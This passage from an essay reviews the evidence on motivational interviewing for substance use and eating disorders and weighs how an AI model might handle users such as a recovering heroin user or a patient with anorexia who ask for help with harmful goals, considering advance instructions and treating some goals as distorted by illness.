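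One of the review's comparisons nearly tests this repair against the rule. In some trials, the other group got an assessment, relevant reading material and the chance to ask questions, but no counselling, which is roughly what an assistant provides if it only supplies facts. Motivational interviewing did no better at first, but was ahead by 0.24 of a standard deviation at the medium-term and long-term follow-ups. If substance use followed a bell curve, the average client who had the interviews would have done better than about 59% of those who had only the information. The clients with a counsellor also got more attention, which may explain some of the difference.

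The reviewers had little confidence in most of these results and could not tell whether the interviews made people more ready to change, which is how they are supposed to work. All the counselling was face to face. For opioids, *Low theoretical fidelity hinders the research on health coaching for opioid reduction* reviewed 11 studies and found that brief motivational interviewing was no better than other approaches.

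The results for eating disorders are worse. Fetahi, Søgaard and Sjögren (2022), in *Estimating the Effect of Motivational Interventions in Patients with Eating Disorders*, found 13 trials. When they pooled the comparable results, the differences from the control groups were negligible, at 0.03 of a standard deviation for motivation and 0.02 for symptoms. Most control groups received another treatment, often an equally intensive one, so motivational methods may work about as well as the alternatives. Ten of the trials had a high risk of bias, and the other three raised some concerns.

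Two of the trials in that review bear on what an assistant could do. Cardi and colleagues gave patients with anorexia motivational sessions by text chat on top of their usual treatment. The patients became more confident that they could change, but this advantage was gone by the follow-up. MacDonald and colleagues compared motivational interviewing with a therapy that pushed for early changes in behaviour. Patients given the second treatment binged and purged less in the first four weeks, but this difference was gone by the end of treatment. The importance they gave to weight and shape also fell more. This is only one trial, but it fits Murphy and colleagues' view that people's thinking often follows what they do. An assistant that only talks about a user's goals may be using the weaker method.

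Some clinicians still expect these methods to help. *Treatment escalation for people with anorexia nervosa* cites Fetahi and colleagues' result but still describes a use for motivational strategies, because patients' mixed feelings are such an obstacle to treatment. The approach also suits an assistant because it is honest and unlikely to insult anyone.

This repair keeps the rule but not quite its spirit, because a counsellor who explores only the client's doubts about drinking, and never her doubts about stopping, is steering her. The repair also doesn't help with someone who has no conflicting goal, or who sees the conflict and chooses thinness. If Ruth decides that university can wait, the assistant must again write the diet unless there is also a limit on harm.

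### Letting the person decide in advance

Tom and Leila resolved not to use, and an assistant could help them keep that resolution. The clearest way would be to let users give instructions in advance. On a calm day, Leila could tell the assistant that if she ever asks for help using heroin, it should refuse, remind her why she quit, and suggest that she call her sister. When it refuses her tonight, it is carrying out her earlier request. This is consistent with the rule, provided that "the user's goals" can include a goal about which of her later requests the assistant should follow.

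People also change their minds for good reasons, and it may seem high-handed to hold someone to an old promise. Leila might need an opioid painkiller after an operation. She could include exceptions in her instruction, or let herself cancel it after a delay of some days. Most cravings would pass in that time, but a considered change of mind would last. The delay would not help against a goal like Ruth's, which may last for years.

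Without an instruction, the assistant would have to guess what the person would endorse if she were well. For Leila, it would have to decide which of her states counts as being well. If it chose the one in which she doesn't want heroin, it would be judging her goal, and the repair would no longer be neutral. Ruth may have been ill since she was 14, so there may be no views she held as a healthy adult to consult. The assistant could predict that she will be glad of treatment later, as many of Tan's patients were, but then it would be relying on goals she doesn't have yet.

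Parents do something like this in the family therapy that NICE recommends for children and young people with anorexia. They take a central role in managing their child's eating at first, on the understanding that this is temporary, and later help the child become more independent. Enhanced cognitive behavior therapy leaves much more to the patient, who has the final say on whether to start and which problems to work on, according to *A conceptual comparison of family-based treatment and enhanced cognitive behavior therapy*. Parents can take over because they know their child and are responsible for her, but an assistant has no comparable standing with an adult it has just met.

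### Calling some ends distorted

The remaining fix is to drop the rule for certain goals. The assistant would tell Ruth that her wish to lose more weight looks like part of an illness, that it won't help her lose weight, and that it would like to help her find treatment. It would not need to find a false belief first.

This is much closer to what clinicians do. NICE calls reaching a healthy weight a key goal in treating anorexia, and does not limit this to patients who share the goal. One therapy it recommends encourages patients to develop a "non-anorexic identity". Another addresses egosyntonic beliefs, which NICE says include patients' values. Murphy and colleagues see the overvaluation of shape and weight as central to every eating disorder, and the other features as largely its results. For bulimia, *Impaired belief updating and devaluation in adult women with bulimia nervosa* suggests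 helping patients to value thinness less and other things, such as their relationships, more.

Treatment aimed at what patients value often fails too. Murphy and colleagues cite early results in which about 60% of outpatients with anorexia could have the enhanced therapy and about 60% of those did well, or about 36% of the whole group. But these clinicians at least have a way to work on the goal when the patient has the facts right, which an assistant following the rule does not.

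An assistant could misuse this permission by calling a religious fast or an unpopular way of life distorted, and it cannot examine anyone. Clinicians have to meet legal conditions before they override a patient's wishes. NICE advises them to use the Mental Health Act only when an eating disorder puts someone's physical health at serious risk, the person refuses treatment, and they can be treated safely only in hospital. An assistant has no tribunal or second opinion to check its judgment.

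On the other hand, the assistant has much less power. It cannot detain Ruth or feed her; it can only say what it thinks and decline to help. Designers could limit the permission to a short published list of goals that are typical of recognised disorders and seriously dangerous, and have the assistant say only that an illness *may* be influencing the user's goal. Some users would still be wrongly told that they might be ill, which is a real harm, though a smaller one than helping a starving person continue to starve.

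Openness also helps, because the assistant no longer has to pass off an objection to Ruth's goal as a correction of her beliefs. If it tells her that it thinks her illness is behind the goal, she can disagree, explain why, or ask a doctor.
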